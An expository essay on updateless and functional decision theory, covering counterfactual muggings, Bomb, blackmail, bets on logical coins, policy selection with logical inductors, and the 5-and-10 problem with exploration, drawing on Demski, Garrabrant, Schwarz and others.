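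In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski distinguishes all-upside problems, such as Agent Simulates Predictor, from mixed-upside problems, such as the counterfactual mugging. Agent Simulates Predictor is all-upside because the agent that chooses updatelessly gets the money itself, in the situation it is in. In the mugging, the agent that pays loses $100, and the gain goes to a possible self who saw heads, which the paying agent no longer believes is real. Demski thinks that the claim to have gained expected value in a mixed-upside case is quite subjective and depends entirely on the prior.

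The distinction is useful for someone designing an agent because a method can handle all-upside cases without handling mixed-upside ones. Demski mentions one such proposal, asymptotic decision theory. Policy selection, which lets an early stage of a logical inductor choose the policy, handles both kinds to a limited extent, and he doubts that any natural method would handle only mixed-upside cases. He suggests combining a mechanism that handles all-upside cases perfectly with another that offers some weaker guarantee for the rest. In a later comment, he describes all-upside cases as ones where the agent has no trade-off to make and only has to recognize the better strategy, which it could do while still calculating its probabilities. But he says he doesn't know how to make this fit well with logical induction.

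One reader objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case. An agent that has simulated the predictor and found the box full gives up $1,000 by taking one box, just as the agent in the mugging gives up $100. The reader thought the difference was that you exist in the mugging whether or not you pay, while in Agent Simulates Predictor, taking both boxes can rule out the world you seem to be in, since the predictor wouldn't have filled the box for someone who takes both.

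Demski agreed and restated his distinction in terms of commitments. Adopting the policy rules out some possible worlds, which is definitely an improvement in an all-upside case but an uncertain gamble in a mixed-upside case. Under logical uncertainty, he added, "what the 'real prior' is is confusing", so updateless choices that are good however the probabilities shift are "much more objectively good". His distinction now depends on how many priors favour the policy, not on who receives the money, and so is close to the unanimity rule.

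Demski allowed that his contrast and the reader's might not coincide, and they don't in an example called Bomb, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is closely related to updateless decision theory. An agent following it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's simulation. In Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs you $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take Right, and she left you a note explaining this. If she had predicted Left, there would be no bomb. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends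 Left, since people who take Left almost never find a bomb there.

Taking Left makes the situation you seem to be in almost impossible, as taking both boxes does when you have found the opaque box full. But a policy of taking Left is still risky. If burning to death is as bad for you as losing L dollars, Left costs L × 10^(−24) dollars on average and Right costs $100, so Left is better only if L is below 10^26. If you think the predictor errs once in a million cases, L must be below 100 million.

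Cases of blackmail also vary in the range of priors under which refusing is better. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher threatens an investing program with a computer virus that will cost it $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. He attacks only programs that he expects to pay. If he always attacks programs that would pay, and attacks those that would refuse with probability r, then refusing is better as long as r is below two thirds. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, a policy of refusing is better only if the blackmailer targets fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Schwarz describes his blackmailer as extremely reliable but not infallible, which doesn't settle whether he is reliable enough. The argument for refusing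 has the same form in both cases, but a small doubt about the blackmailer's reliability that wouldn't matter in the first case can reverse the answer in the second.

### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Chris Leong and a LessWrong writer known as Cousin_it independently devised a symmetrical version of the mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks you for $100 either way. After heads, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. After tails, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. There are four policies:

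| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Always paying dominates never paying, so it is better under every prior about the coin. But an agent that conditions on the result and then ignores the other side will never pay. After heads, it treats its response to tails as fixed, sees that paying costs $100, and refuses. It refuses after tails for the same reason. It gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, when always paying would have given it $9,900 either way.

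But always paying doesn't dominate paying on only one side. If h is the probability of heads, paying only on heads is worth 10,000 − 10,100h, so always paying beats it exactly when h is above 1/101. Likewise, always paying beats paying only on tails exactly when the probability of tails is above 1/101. The original mugging has the same threshold, because once you have decided to pay on heads, you still have to decide whether to pay $100 on tails for the sake of $10,000 on heads, which is the choice Omega gives you there.

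A problem is therefore all-upside only compared with a particular alternative. For someone who sees heads, always paying is worth $9,900 more than never paying and $100 less than paying on tails only. The example shows that an agent should not refuse on both sides, whatever its prior, but not that it should pay on a side whose opposite it thinks extremely unlikely.

Someone who rejects updateless choice can also explain the gain without caring about worlds that don't exist. If you know that you would respond to heads and tails in the same way, you can infer from your decision to pay after heads that Omega has predicted payment after tails. You pay $100 and expect $10,000 in the world you are in, much as you would take one box in Newcomb's problem. This reply depends on your two responses matching. If Omega asks for $100 after heads and $200 after tails, always paying still dominates never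 paying, with gains of $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails. But you have a little less reason to assume that your responses would match, and an agent that doesn't assume this has to compare whole policies.

Leong later replaced the reward with a threat. In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would do if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. Omega then explains the arrangement and asks you for $1. If the prediction is that you would have refused, Omega does $1 million of damage to you. Whichever way the coin lands, always paying costs $1 and never paying costs $1 million. Paying only on heads costs $1,000,001 on heads and nothing on tails. The higher stakes make the one-sided policies harder to defend, but paying only on heads still beats always paying if you think that heads has a probability below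 about one in a million.

The responses to Leong's version show that a dominance argument can settle little. One reader said that he would refuse because the self who faces the punishment doesn't exist. Others replied that Omega would predict the same refusal from his counterpart and punish him in the actual world. Another reader objected that the change from a bribe to a threat matters, since a habit of giving in to threats attracts more of them, and Leong asked readers to assume that nobody would ever know. Someone else noted that you must specify the range of problems before asking whether one method of deciding dominates another, since a method that loses to Omega may do better on other problems.

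### Scoring acts and scoring policies

Soares and Fallenstein claim that agents that choose policies outperform agents that condition on their observations whenever the two methods give different answers. They argue that an agent that chooses policies can always choose to act as if it had conditioned, but an agent that conditions can't always act as if it had chosen the best policy. The argument is sound for a single prior p, because the best policy under p does at least as well under p as any other policy. It gives no guarantee under a different prior. For example, an agent that assumes a fair coin will pay Omega, but if the coin lands heads one time in 200, the agent will lose an average of $49.50 per toss compared with an agent that refuses.

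Like the case for paying Omega, the argument also counts outcomes in worlds that the agent has ruled out. Schwarz, who reviewed the paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, argues that the claim to do better depends on how you measure success. One of his examples is a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and compare people who always take only the million-dollar box, even if they can see that it is empty, with people who always take both:

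| | Sees the million | Sees an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | $1,000,000 (99% of the time) | $0 (1%) | $990,000 |
| Always takes both | $1,001,000 (1%) | $1,000 (99%) | $11,000 |

Among people who see the million, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among people who see an empty box. Yet those who take one box are far richer on average, because nearly all of them see the million. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about whether to judge a decision by comparing people who see the same thing or by comparing the overall averages.

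Schwarz thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. By that test, selfish agents generally do better with causal decision theory. He admits he can't prove that his test is the right one. He also grants that an engineer might reasonably want an agent with a high total payoff over its lifetime, and that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lives with functional decision theory. But the engineer could get a similar result by building an agent that follows causal decision theory and either cares about others or is too proud to give in to blackmail.

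MacAskill defends the columns with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what state you are in and what each act will yield, you should choose the act that yields the most. This means taking Right in Bomb and refusing to pay in the counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed tails. An agent that follows this principle can miss good bets, even though the principle seems almost too obvious to need an argument. Suppose a predictor offers to bet its $2 against your $1 on a fair coin. Neither of you can enforce payment, and the predictor pays its losses only to people it predicts would pay theirs. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs never pays after losing, so the predictor never pays it either, and the agent misses a bet worth an average of 50 cents per toss.

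MacAskill can accept that it would be good to be the kind of agent that pays. He distinguishes a criterion for judging acts from a procedure for making decisions. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. A causal decision theorist can say that defecting is the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma and also that a cooperative character is the right one to have, since each has better effects than its alternatives. MacAskill thinks functional decision theory addresses the question of which procedure to run, so he finds it odd to treat it as a rival to causal decision theory. He also finds it unconvincing as an answer to that question, because the best procedure depends on the world and would probably consist of rough heuristics.

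Which decision theory does best depends on the world the agent is in. A critic in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who accepts functional decision theory. One reply is that you could invent such a world for any decision theory, which is why defenders of functional decision theory limit their claims to "fair" problems. Yudkowsky and Soares describe these as problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Schwarz answers that causal decision theorists won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. If the set of problems is restricted, one can say that one theory beats another on all of them, but each side would restrict the set differently.

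Demski's standard is more definite. He says that updateless decision theory gets the most utility, meaning the highest expected utility with respect to its own prior. MacAskill objects that following the prior can be clearly wrong. If your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus, ordering by the prior would get you avocado. Demski replies that the prior is for ranking policies, and the best policy is to order whichever filling you turn out to like, just as the walker's best policy was to take the umbrella only under dark clouds. That answers the sandwich objection, but in Bomb and the mugging the policy with the highest expected utility doesn't follow the agent's later beliefs, and the two sides still disagree about those cases.

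For those cases, Demski proposes that every decision problem should be stated with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. The description of Bomb implies that the predictor could have predicted Left, and the construction would supply a probability for each possibility. He then scores a policy by how well it does over everything the construction can produce. This makes "better" definite by fixing one prior, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a decision should be judged from the agent's current situation. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse between deeply held intuitions, and notes that many people think the two sides are attempting different things.

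Demski's standard gives clear answers only where the prior is clear, even for those who accept it. He says it works for single-player games, leaving logical uncertainty aside. He explains that the original paper on functional decision theory didn't use the standard because the paper focused on examples where logical uncertainty makes "expected utility according to the prior" unclear.

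## Bets on a logical coin and the choice of a state of ignorance

Omega can run the counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, which is a hard-to-compute mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss. For example, Omega might compute a remote digit of pi and treat even as tails and odd as heads. If you assign each parity a probability of one half before doing any calculation, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as with a fair coin.

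One argument for paying doesn't require caring about impossible worlds. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that can't compute the digit and has to write a program to face Omega in its place. The program will have as much computing power as it needs. The agent only has to decide whether the program pays if asked, which amounts to taking or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent willing to bet on digits of pi at all should take that bet and write a program that pays. If the same agent would refuse after computing the digit itself, it has a reason to replace its own way of deciding with another, which means it isn't reflectively consistent.

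Slepnev found this startling. It suggests that an agent needs a fixed set of starting probabilities for mathematical statements, and that it should keep using them to decide whether to pay even when the digit's parity has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a solution should have the agent pay Omega as if it had never calculated the digit, but still calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet.

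In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski has Omega return every week, forever, and use the same digit each time. Omega asks you for $100 each week, and would have given you $10,000 each week if the digit had been odd. By your starting probabilities, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, even though you have now paid $10,000 in total. Demski suspects that many people will come to feel they are wasting money on a world that isn't real.

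Readers of Slepnev's post disagreed about whether a digit is really different from a coin. One imagined a safe that you can open once you have solved a mathematical problem. Your ignorance of its contents is ordinary, yet it feels exactly like your ignorance of the solution. Another reader thought the two differ in what you learn. When you see a coin land tails, you learn which possible world you are in, and your list of possible worlds can stay the same. But when you compute a digit, you learn that some worlds never belonged on the list, so you need to evaluate the policies again. This reader tentatively concluded that you should not pay.

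### How much arithmetic to use

An agent that accepts the case for paying still has to choose which mathematics to ignore. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski considers a mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. The agent has many quick ways to improve its guess about this, and Demski asks how many it should use before judging the gamble. He gives no figures, so the ones below are a new calculation from the density of primes and the stakes in Nesov's original problem.

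Let N be a 100-digit number just below 10^100. Omega asks you for $100 if N is composite, and gives you $10,000 if N is prime and Omega predicts that you would have paid if N were composite. As in the original mugging, paying is the better policy only if the probability of the good outcome, here that N is prime, is above 1/101, or about 0.99%.

| What the agent takes into account | Probability that N is prime | Expected gain from a policy of paying | Better policy |
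|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | +$4,950 | Pay |
| How common primes are near 10^100 | 0.43% | −$56 | Refuse |
| Also that N is odd | 0.87% | −$12 | Refuse |
| Also that 3 doesn't divide N | 1.30% | +$32 | Pay |
| A full test, which shows that N is composite | 0% | −$100 | Refuse |

About one number in 230 is prime at this size, since the natural logarithm of 10^100 is about 230. Half of all numbers are odd, including every large prime, so learning that N is odd doubles its chance of being prime. A third of all numbers are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, so learning that N is one of them triples the original chance. If you divide N by every prime below 1,000 and find no factor, the chance rises to a little over 5%, and paying is worth about $440. If you then find that 1,009 divides N, the chance drops to zero.

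The better policy changes three times down the table, although each row after the first uses the facts it includes correctly. The first row is hard to defend, because an agent that gives N a 50% chance of being prime ignores that every second number is even. Demski wants an agent that is ignorant enough to give Omega the money but not so ignorant that it fails to understand the problem and acts at random. He sees "no apparent line in the sand" between these two levels of ignorance.

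The disagreement narrows as the prize grows relative to the payment. If Omega offered $1 million instead of $10,000, paying would be better at any probability above about 0.01%, and only the agent that had finished the full test would refuse. If Omega offered only $100, the agent in the first row would be indifferent and the others would refuse.

### Letting an early stage choose

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a method that uses an early stage of a logical inductor as the agent's state of ignorance. If the agent has to act on day n, a function f gives the earlier day, f(n). The agent runs its inductor up to day f(n), uses that day's prices to calculate the expected utility of each policy on a finite list, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. It then runs the inductor on to day n, gives the new prices to the chosen policy, and does whatever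 the policy outputs.

A policy here is a program that takes a day's prices as input and returns an action. The early stage decides only how to use what the agent learns between day f(n) and day n, so the agent doesn't have to throw that knowledge away. For an ordinary bet on a digit of pi, the early stage can pick the policy "bet on whichever parity has the higher price on day n", which will win if the inductor has computed the digit by then. For Omega's mugging, the early stage can pick "pay if asked", whatever the later prices are. This combination was a goal in the 2013 workshop notes.

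The list of policies has to grow over time so that it eventually includes the best one, but it can't grow too fast. Suppose a thousand policies are each worth $10, and the market's estimates are off by a few dollars in either direction. The policy with the highest estimate will seem to be worth well over $10, and an agent that always picks the top policy will keep getting less than it expects. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can make money by betting that the top policies are overpriced, and this corrects the estimates. The agent also has to try policies at unpredictable times, because otherwise it might never learn what they lead to.

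Demski argues that an agent built this way will eventually pay in the mugging if the logical coin is too hard for the market to compute by day f(n). The agent also takes one box in Agent Simulates Predictor if f(n) is early enough for the predictor to work out which policy the agent will choose.

Another of his examples concerns an agent whose creator examined its code and ran it only because it would predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but never having existed would be worse. It will choose a policy of planting them only if it chooses before it has worked out that it exists. If its axioms or its sensory data already imply that it exists, policy selection can't easily solve the problem.

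Policy selection seems to fail on at least one puzzle, whatever f is. In Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent is trying out a policy at random. Demski sketches a proof, based on ideas he credits mainly to Eisenstat, that the agent will eventually convince itself that crossing is always bad and will cross only in its random trials. A slower f can postpone this but not prevent it. Demski hadn't checked the sketch in detail, and one commenter doubted it.

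### Too early and too late

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inductor's prices make no sense before day 100 and that it computes a certain digit of pi on day 500. If f(n) is the square root of n, then from day 10,000 until day 250,000 the agent picks its policy using prices that make sense but don't yet reflect the digit. After that, the prices used to pick the policy reflect the digit, and if the digit is even, the agent refuses to pay. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, those prices don't reflect the digit until day 2^500, or about 10^150. But they also don't make sense until day 2^100, or about 10^30, and until then the agent may adopt a terrible policy.

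Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays on easier logical coins has to take more absurd possibilities seriously. He calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it depends on a good choice of f but includes no method for making one. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), he adds that logical induction gives "essentially no guarantees" about the quality of beliefs after a short time.

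Letting the early stage postpone the choice might help. Waiting for better prices and then choosing a policy is itself a policy, and a related theory, UDT 2, lets the agent decide how long to think before it commits. This works only if the early prices are accurate enough to indicate how unreliable they are. If the market badly overestimates some foolish policy, waiting will appear to have no benefit.

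Commenters on the 2017 post suggested other repairs. One proposed that the agent look for muggings at the start and immediately decide how to respond, but Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to detect a mugging. Another proposed an additional level, in which day f(f(n)) determines how to use day f(n), which then determines how to use day n. A third replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much but leave more to the silly decisions of a very early stage. This commenter thought the problem has no general solution, because an agent can know exactly which information to ignore only if it has already thought about everything or was lucky with its starting beliefs.

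The prime-number case adds a further difficulty. An agent betting on a digit of pi might plausibly pay until some day and refuse from then on, so one could at least ask which day that is. But an inductor that learned the facts about N in the order of the table would favour paying, then refusing, then paying again, then refusing for good. Moving f(n) later doesn't take such an agent steadily from paying to refusing, and a small change in f could reverse the decision in either direction.

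### Whether the agent can know that the coin is hard

Policy selection gives the money to Omega only if the coin is too hard for the early stage. One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued that an agent in this position can't know that the coin is hard. In the commenter's model, the agent and Omega both reason by searching for proofs. The agent can search only short proofs, while Omega can search medium-length ones, which are long enough for it to simulate the agent completely. Only a long proof can settle the coin.

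If the coin is true, the agent loses $100 by paying. If the coin is false, it receives $10,000, provided that Omega finds a medium-length proof of "if the coin is true, the agent pays". The agent looks for short proofs of what each action would yield under each value of the coin. It then adds the two payoffs for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

There is a short proof that paying yields −$100 if the coin is true and $10,000 if it is false, for a total of $9,900. Refusing could beat this only if Omega had a medium proof of "if the coin is true, the agent pays". But if the agent refuses, there is also a medium proof that it refuses. Combining the two would give a medium proof that the coin is false, and by assumption there isn't one. So the agent pays.

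The commenter's "huge problem" with this result was that we know the coin is hard and the agent doesn't. The agent can't rule out a medium proof that the coin is false. If there were one, "if the coin is true, the agent pays" would have a medium proof for every agent, because a false condition implies anything, and Omega would also reward agents that refuse. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no medium proof shows the coin is false. That would also prove that medium proofs never lead to a contradiction, since anything follows from a contradiction, and an agent limited to short proofs can't prove this. It pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. The commenter concluded that an agent too weak to compute the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard, and expected a logical inductor to have the same problem.

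The reply was that an inductor doesn't need a proof. It could guess that a coin is hard based on experience with similar calculations, or on the kind of assumption cryptographers make about which problems are hard. If it has no basis for such a guess, it should take seriously the possibility that Omega will find the coin easy.

Let h be the probability that Omega rewards even those who refuse to pay, given that the coin is false. At Nesov's stakes, if the coin is equally likely to be true or false, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $5,000 × h. The agent should therefore pay unless h is above 99%, so a rough guess at h is enough.

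The commenter conceded that the reply might be right. In that case, the agent could spend a short, fixed time choosing a successor program with high expected utility and then run it. This is very close to policy selection and has the same weakness, which is that the successor could be terrible if the time is too short.

### What Omega would have to imagine

If the digit is odd, Omega has to determine what you would have done if it had been even. With a coin, Omega can run your program and tell it that the coin landed tails, but a program told that the digit is even can compute the digit and check. Suppose your program does this and pays only if the digit is odd. When the digit is odd, an Omega that simply runs the program will see it pay and will hand over $10,000. When the digit is even, the program refuses to pay, so it never loses anything.

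To prevent this, Omega has to alter the program so that its calculation comes out even, and then see what the program does. One reader of Slepnev's post thought this change left the problem undefined, because an agent that had really checked the digit would have found that it was odd. Another discussion in the same thread produced a rule for Omega. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both provable, since their condition is false. Under the rule, Omega goes by whichever statement has the shorter proof.

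This rule doesn't work if the parity of the digit has a very short proof, since the agent may then have no way to arrange a shorter proof that it pays. One reply was that a fact can count as a logical coin only if it is harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. Nobody would have committed in advance to a deal that pays only if 1 is not equal to 1.

What the agent should learn before choosing a policy depends on which facts Omega leaves unchanged. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Omega gives you $2 if the bit is 1 and you would have paid $1 had it been 0. You can first look at an auxiliary bit that matches the main bit 75% of the time. If you don't look, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If you look and see a 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If you see a 0, paying is worth −$0.25, so you refuse. You see a 1 half the time,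 so looking first is worth $0.625 on average, which is better than not looking.

This assumes that Omega leaves the auxiliary bit as it is when it imagines the main bit as 0. Suppose Omega imagines the auxiliary bit as 0 too. If you look first and see a 1, paying can't affect Omega's prediction, so you refuse. If you see a 0, paying is still worth −$0.25, so you refuse again. You get nothing, but would have made $0.50 on average by deciding to pay without looking. The agent should therefore learn whatever Omega will hold fixed, and choose its policy before it learns the rest.

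In Demski's prime-number problem, this rule favours using some of the shortcuts. Suppose that when N is prime, Omega asks what you would have done if N had been composite but still not divisible by 2 or 3. If you go only by the density of primes, always paying loses $56 on average and never paying gets nothing. Paying only if neither 2 nor 3 divides N gains about $10.50. If Omega also holds fixed the absence of any factor below 1,000, you can check for all of those factors and gain about $36. You could gain at most about $43, by collecting the prize on every prime and never paying. But Omega can't hold every fact about N fixed and still imagine N as composite, and the usual description of the mugging doesn't specify which facts Omega holds fixed.

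For a logical inductor, there may be no natural way to specify counterfactuals in which a digit of pi is different. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that a powerful universal inductor already has the digits of pi in its probabilities. Its traders may compute pi by many methods, including some that disguise the calculation and some that check themselves for tampering. To make a false digit consistent with all of this, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics. If it changed only the calculations it recognizes, the others would still give the true digit.

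Suppose two inductors are both sure, correctly, that the digit is odd. Each adopts a policy of paying on even, because this seems to cost nothing. In the first, most of the influential traders compute pi in a disguised form that Omega overlooks. When Omega simulates this inductor with an even digit, the simulated inductor still believes that the digit is odd, so it adopts the same policy and pays. In the second, Omega finds and changes the calculation. The simulated inductor believes in advance that the digit is even, expects a policy of paying to cost it money, and refuses. Omega rewards only the first inductor, although both had the same beliefs and chose the same policy in the actual world.

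A sceptic can conclude that the problem is unfair because Omega is rewarding a way of thinking instead of a decision. Omega has also tampered with the probabilities the second inductor uses to decide. If someone makes a copy of you that is convinced the moon is about to hit the Earth, and then rewards or punishes you for what the copy does, you can't be expected to have a policy that handles this well.

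But Omega can run a mugging on a logical coin without faking any mathematics. Suppose nobody can learn anything about the parity of the 10^10th digit of pi in 10^5 steps of computation, but anyone can compute it in 10^100 steps. Early on, when everyone has only 10^5 steps, Omega estimates the probability p that you will pay $1 later if the digit is odd. Later, when everyone has 10^100 steps, Omega gives you $10 with probability p if the digit is even. If it is odd, you choose whether to pay Omega $1.

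Omega makes its prediction while it is as ignorant of the digit as you are, so it doesn't need to imagine a false digit or alter your calculations. If it predicts you correctly, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 by the early probabilities, and refusing is worth nothing. The charge of unfairness doesn't apply to this version. It is also clear which state of ignorance is relevant, because by stipulation nobody can learn anything about the digit early on. If the coin were the primality of N, 10^5 steps would be enough to check for some small factors, and you would again have to decide which checks to make before choosing a policy.

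### Using the predictor's ignorance

Another reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggested looking at Omega's state of mind instead of the agent's. Suppose Omega tells you that it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, provided that you would pay $1 if it weren't. The reader thought you should ask how Omega came to choose that statement and use your real uncertainty about this, rather than try to recreate a time when you didn't know the second prime.

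Demski objected that an agent is reflectively consistent if it chooses its policy by its own prior, and he saw no comparable reason to use Omega's. Some muggings are bad deals. For example, you wouldn't want to give up $10 in the real world for $1 million in a world you always thought incredibly unlikely, just because Omega thought it likely.

Demski then wondered whether he was wrong, because Omega might be simulating a copy of you with altered beliefs, who thinks the unlikely world is real. Each of you decides whether the other gets paid, so you might both do better by cooperating, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But he still wouldn't pay an Omega that was very likely to ask for the $10 and very unlikely to have to give anything in return.

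The reader agreed that you probably shouldn't pay over the second prime, but maintained that it matters how Omega chooses the statement. If Omega searches for complicated statements that are false, you shouldn't pay, even if you can't tell whether they are false. At Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying this Omega loses $100 every time. Demski described the opposite case, in which Omega arrives at an absurdity such as "P and not P" by a process that was equally likely to select a true sentence. A policy of paying then gains an average of $4,950 per offer, and you might follow it even though you never doubted that "P and not P" is false.

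In Demski's fair process, the agent is uncertain about which sentence Omega will select and doesn't need to be ignorant of any mathematics, so the problem is an ordinary counterfactual mugging in which the selection takes the place of the coin. The same is true if Omega picks a digit's position at random. A commenter on Slepnev's post described an Omega that asks whether the 10^10th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, and chose those numbers for whimsical reasons unrelated to pi. Someone else answered that if they could verify this, they would treat the event as random with a probability of 0.3. They were content to keep paying such an Omega even once the digit was as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, because nobody could use the arrangement to drain their money.

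This approach works only if the agent can find out how Omega chooses sentences, or at least has a reasonable prior about it. The agent also has to judge the policy by what it knew before learning which sentence Omega chose. If it starts out knowing that Omega picked "P and not P", even an Omega that chose fairly will seem to have picked the sentence to avoid paying.

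## Whether experience removes the dependence on starting beliefs

An agent that meets Omega only once has to rely on its own probabilities. If Omega came back every day with a different remote digit of pi, the agent could use the past results instead. With Nesov's stakes, and with odd digits counting as heads, a policy of paying earns an average of $4,950 a day if half of the digits are odd, while a policy of refusing earns nothing. After 1,000 days, the agent that pays should be ahead by about $4.95 million, give or take $160,000.

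### What a long record can settle

One logical inductor might initially price "today's digit is odd" at half a cent, which makes paying a bad deal, while another prices it at 90 cents. But if the digits are pseudorandom and half of them are odd, every inductor's price for a new digit being odd approaches 50 cents. Paying is the better policy at any price above about 1 cent, so both inductors eventually favour it, though they aren't guaranteed to do so by any particular date.

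*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) describes an agent that uses long-run averages to choose from a finite list of strategies. Each time it faces a problem, it works out what each strategy would have averaged over the sequence so far. It switches only if another strategy is ahead of its current one by more than a fixed margin, so it can't alternate forever between two that are almost equal. Under certain conditions, its own average ends up within that margin of the best strategy's. This agent still pays Omega on a day when it knows that the digit is even, because the averages include the days with odd digits.

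One condition is that the effects of early choices fade. For example, an agent with $1,000 and no credit goes broke if the first ten digits are all even, which happens with probability 1/1,024. If Omega asked for everything the agent owned, the first even digit would end the sequence. The agent also has to find out how the digits came out and what the other strategies would have earned. The post assumes a trustworthy method for calculating those earnings.

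The problems also have to belong to one sequence, and somebody has to choose it. If the sequence contains only the days when the digit is even, always paying loses an average of $100. The agent faces the same request on those days whichever sequence they belong to. The post compares choosing a sequence to choosing a prior and suggests picking the broader sequence unless there is a reason not to.

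The record also doesn't show that maximizing the average is right. Someone who rejects updateless choice can accept the frequency and still refuse once they know the digit.

### Bets that nobody ever settles

The agent can check the digits by calculation, but it can't learn this way how Omega treats people who pay. If it always refuses to pay, it never sees Omega hand over $10,000, and it may go on believing that Omega wouldn't.

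A simpler choice shows how long such a belief can last. *5 and 10*, a LessWrong reference entry, describes how an agent that wants money and can take either $5 or $10 might choose the $5. The agent knows that it always takes whichever is worth more, so it reasons that if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be worth more than the $10. It therefore takes the $5.

Garrabrant gives a version with a logical inductor in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Every day, the agent uses the inductor's conditional prices to compare the expected payoffs of taking the $5 and taking the $10, and it takes the sum with the higher expected payoff. One trader starts with most of the market's wealth and spends it on conditional bets, which are refunded if the condition turns out to be false. Its bets hold the expected payoff of the $5 at $5, which is accurate, and that of the $10 at about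 $0, so the agent takes the $5. The trader breaks even on its bets about the $5, and the market refunds its bets about the $10 because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. Traders who value the $10 correctly have too little wealth to move its price, and they never profit from their bets on it because those are refunded too.

This doesn't conflict with the theorems about convergence. If the agent never takes the $10, the prices of "the agent takes the $10" and "the agent takes the $10 and receives $10" both go to zero, but their ratio, the conditional probability, can still be almost anything. When the first price is 0.001, the second could be 0.00001 or 0.00099. Both are within 0.001 of the correct value, zero, but one makes the conditional probability 1% and the other 99%. An inductor with a different initial distribution of wealth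 could lead its agent to take the $10 every day, and no amount of further experience would make the two agents choose the same way.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) objects that this construction doesn't work with the original algorithm. That algorithm limits a trader's bets only by what the trader could still lose, so once the deductive process has published a proof that taking the $10 yields $10, a trader can bet on this with an order large enough to outweigh the wealthy trader's. But the post also reports a strong suspicion that, with a suitable order of proofs, any inductor could be made to settle on either sum, in which case the outcome would still depend on something other than which sum is larger.

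A commenter on Garrabrant's post agreed that proofs can deal with the 5-and-10 problem, but saw it as an example of a wider difficulty, which is that agents have to generalize from experience when they can't prove the consequences of a decision in time. Another commenter suggested giving money to traders who would keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Someone replied that the wealthy trader loses only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes, so it isn't enough for the market to assign some probability to that action.

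### Trying actions at random

The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes an action it doesn't think is best. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes the $10 whenever the price of "the agent takes the $10" falls below a small threshold, say 1 cent, and does the same with the $5. The market can't predict when this will happen. The wealthy trader loses its bets on those days, and the agent learns to take the $10 on all but about 1% of days.

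In this example, exploration lowers the agent's average payoff only slightly, from $10 to about $9.95. It can do much more harm in other settings. An agent with a 1% chance each day of trying something fatal has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 days.

The agent also learns from exploration only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Garrabrant adds a bonus to the choice between $5 and $10. The bonus is $100 times the probability that the inductor gave to the agent taking the $5. An agent that takes the $5 on 99% of days gets a bonus of $99 whatever it does today, because the inductor can't predict when it will explore. It receives $104 on ordinary days and $109 on days when it explores by taking the $10. The $10 looks better, so the agent switches to it. The probability of it taking the $5 then falls to 1%, and the agent ends up with $11 a day.

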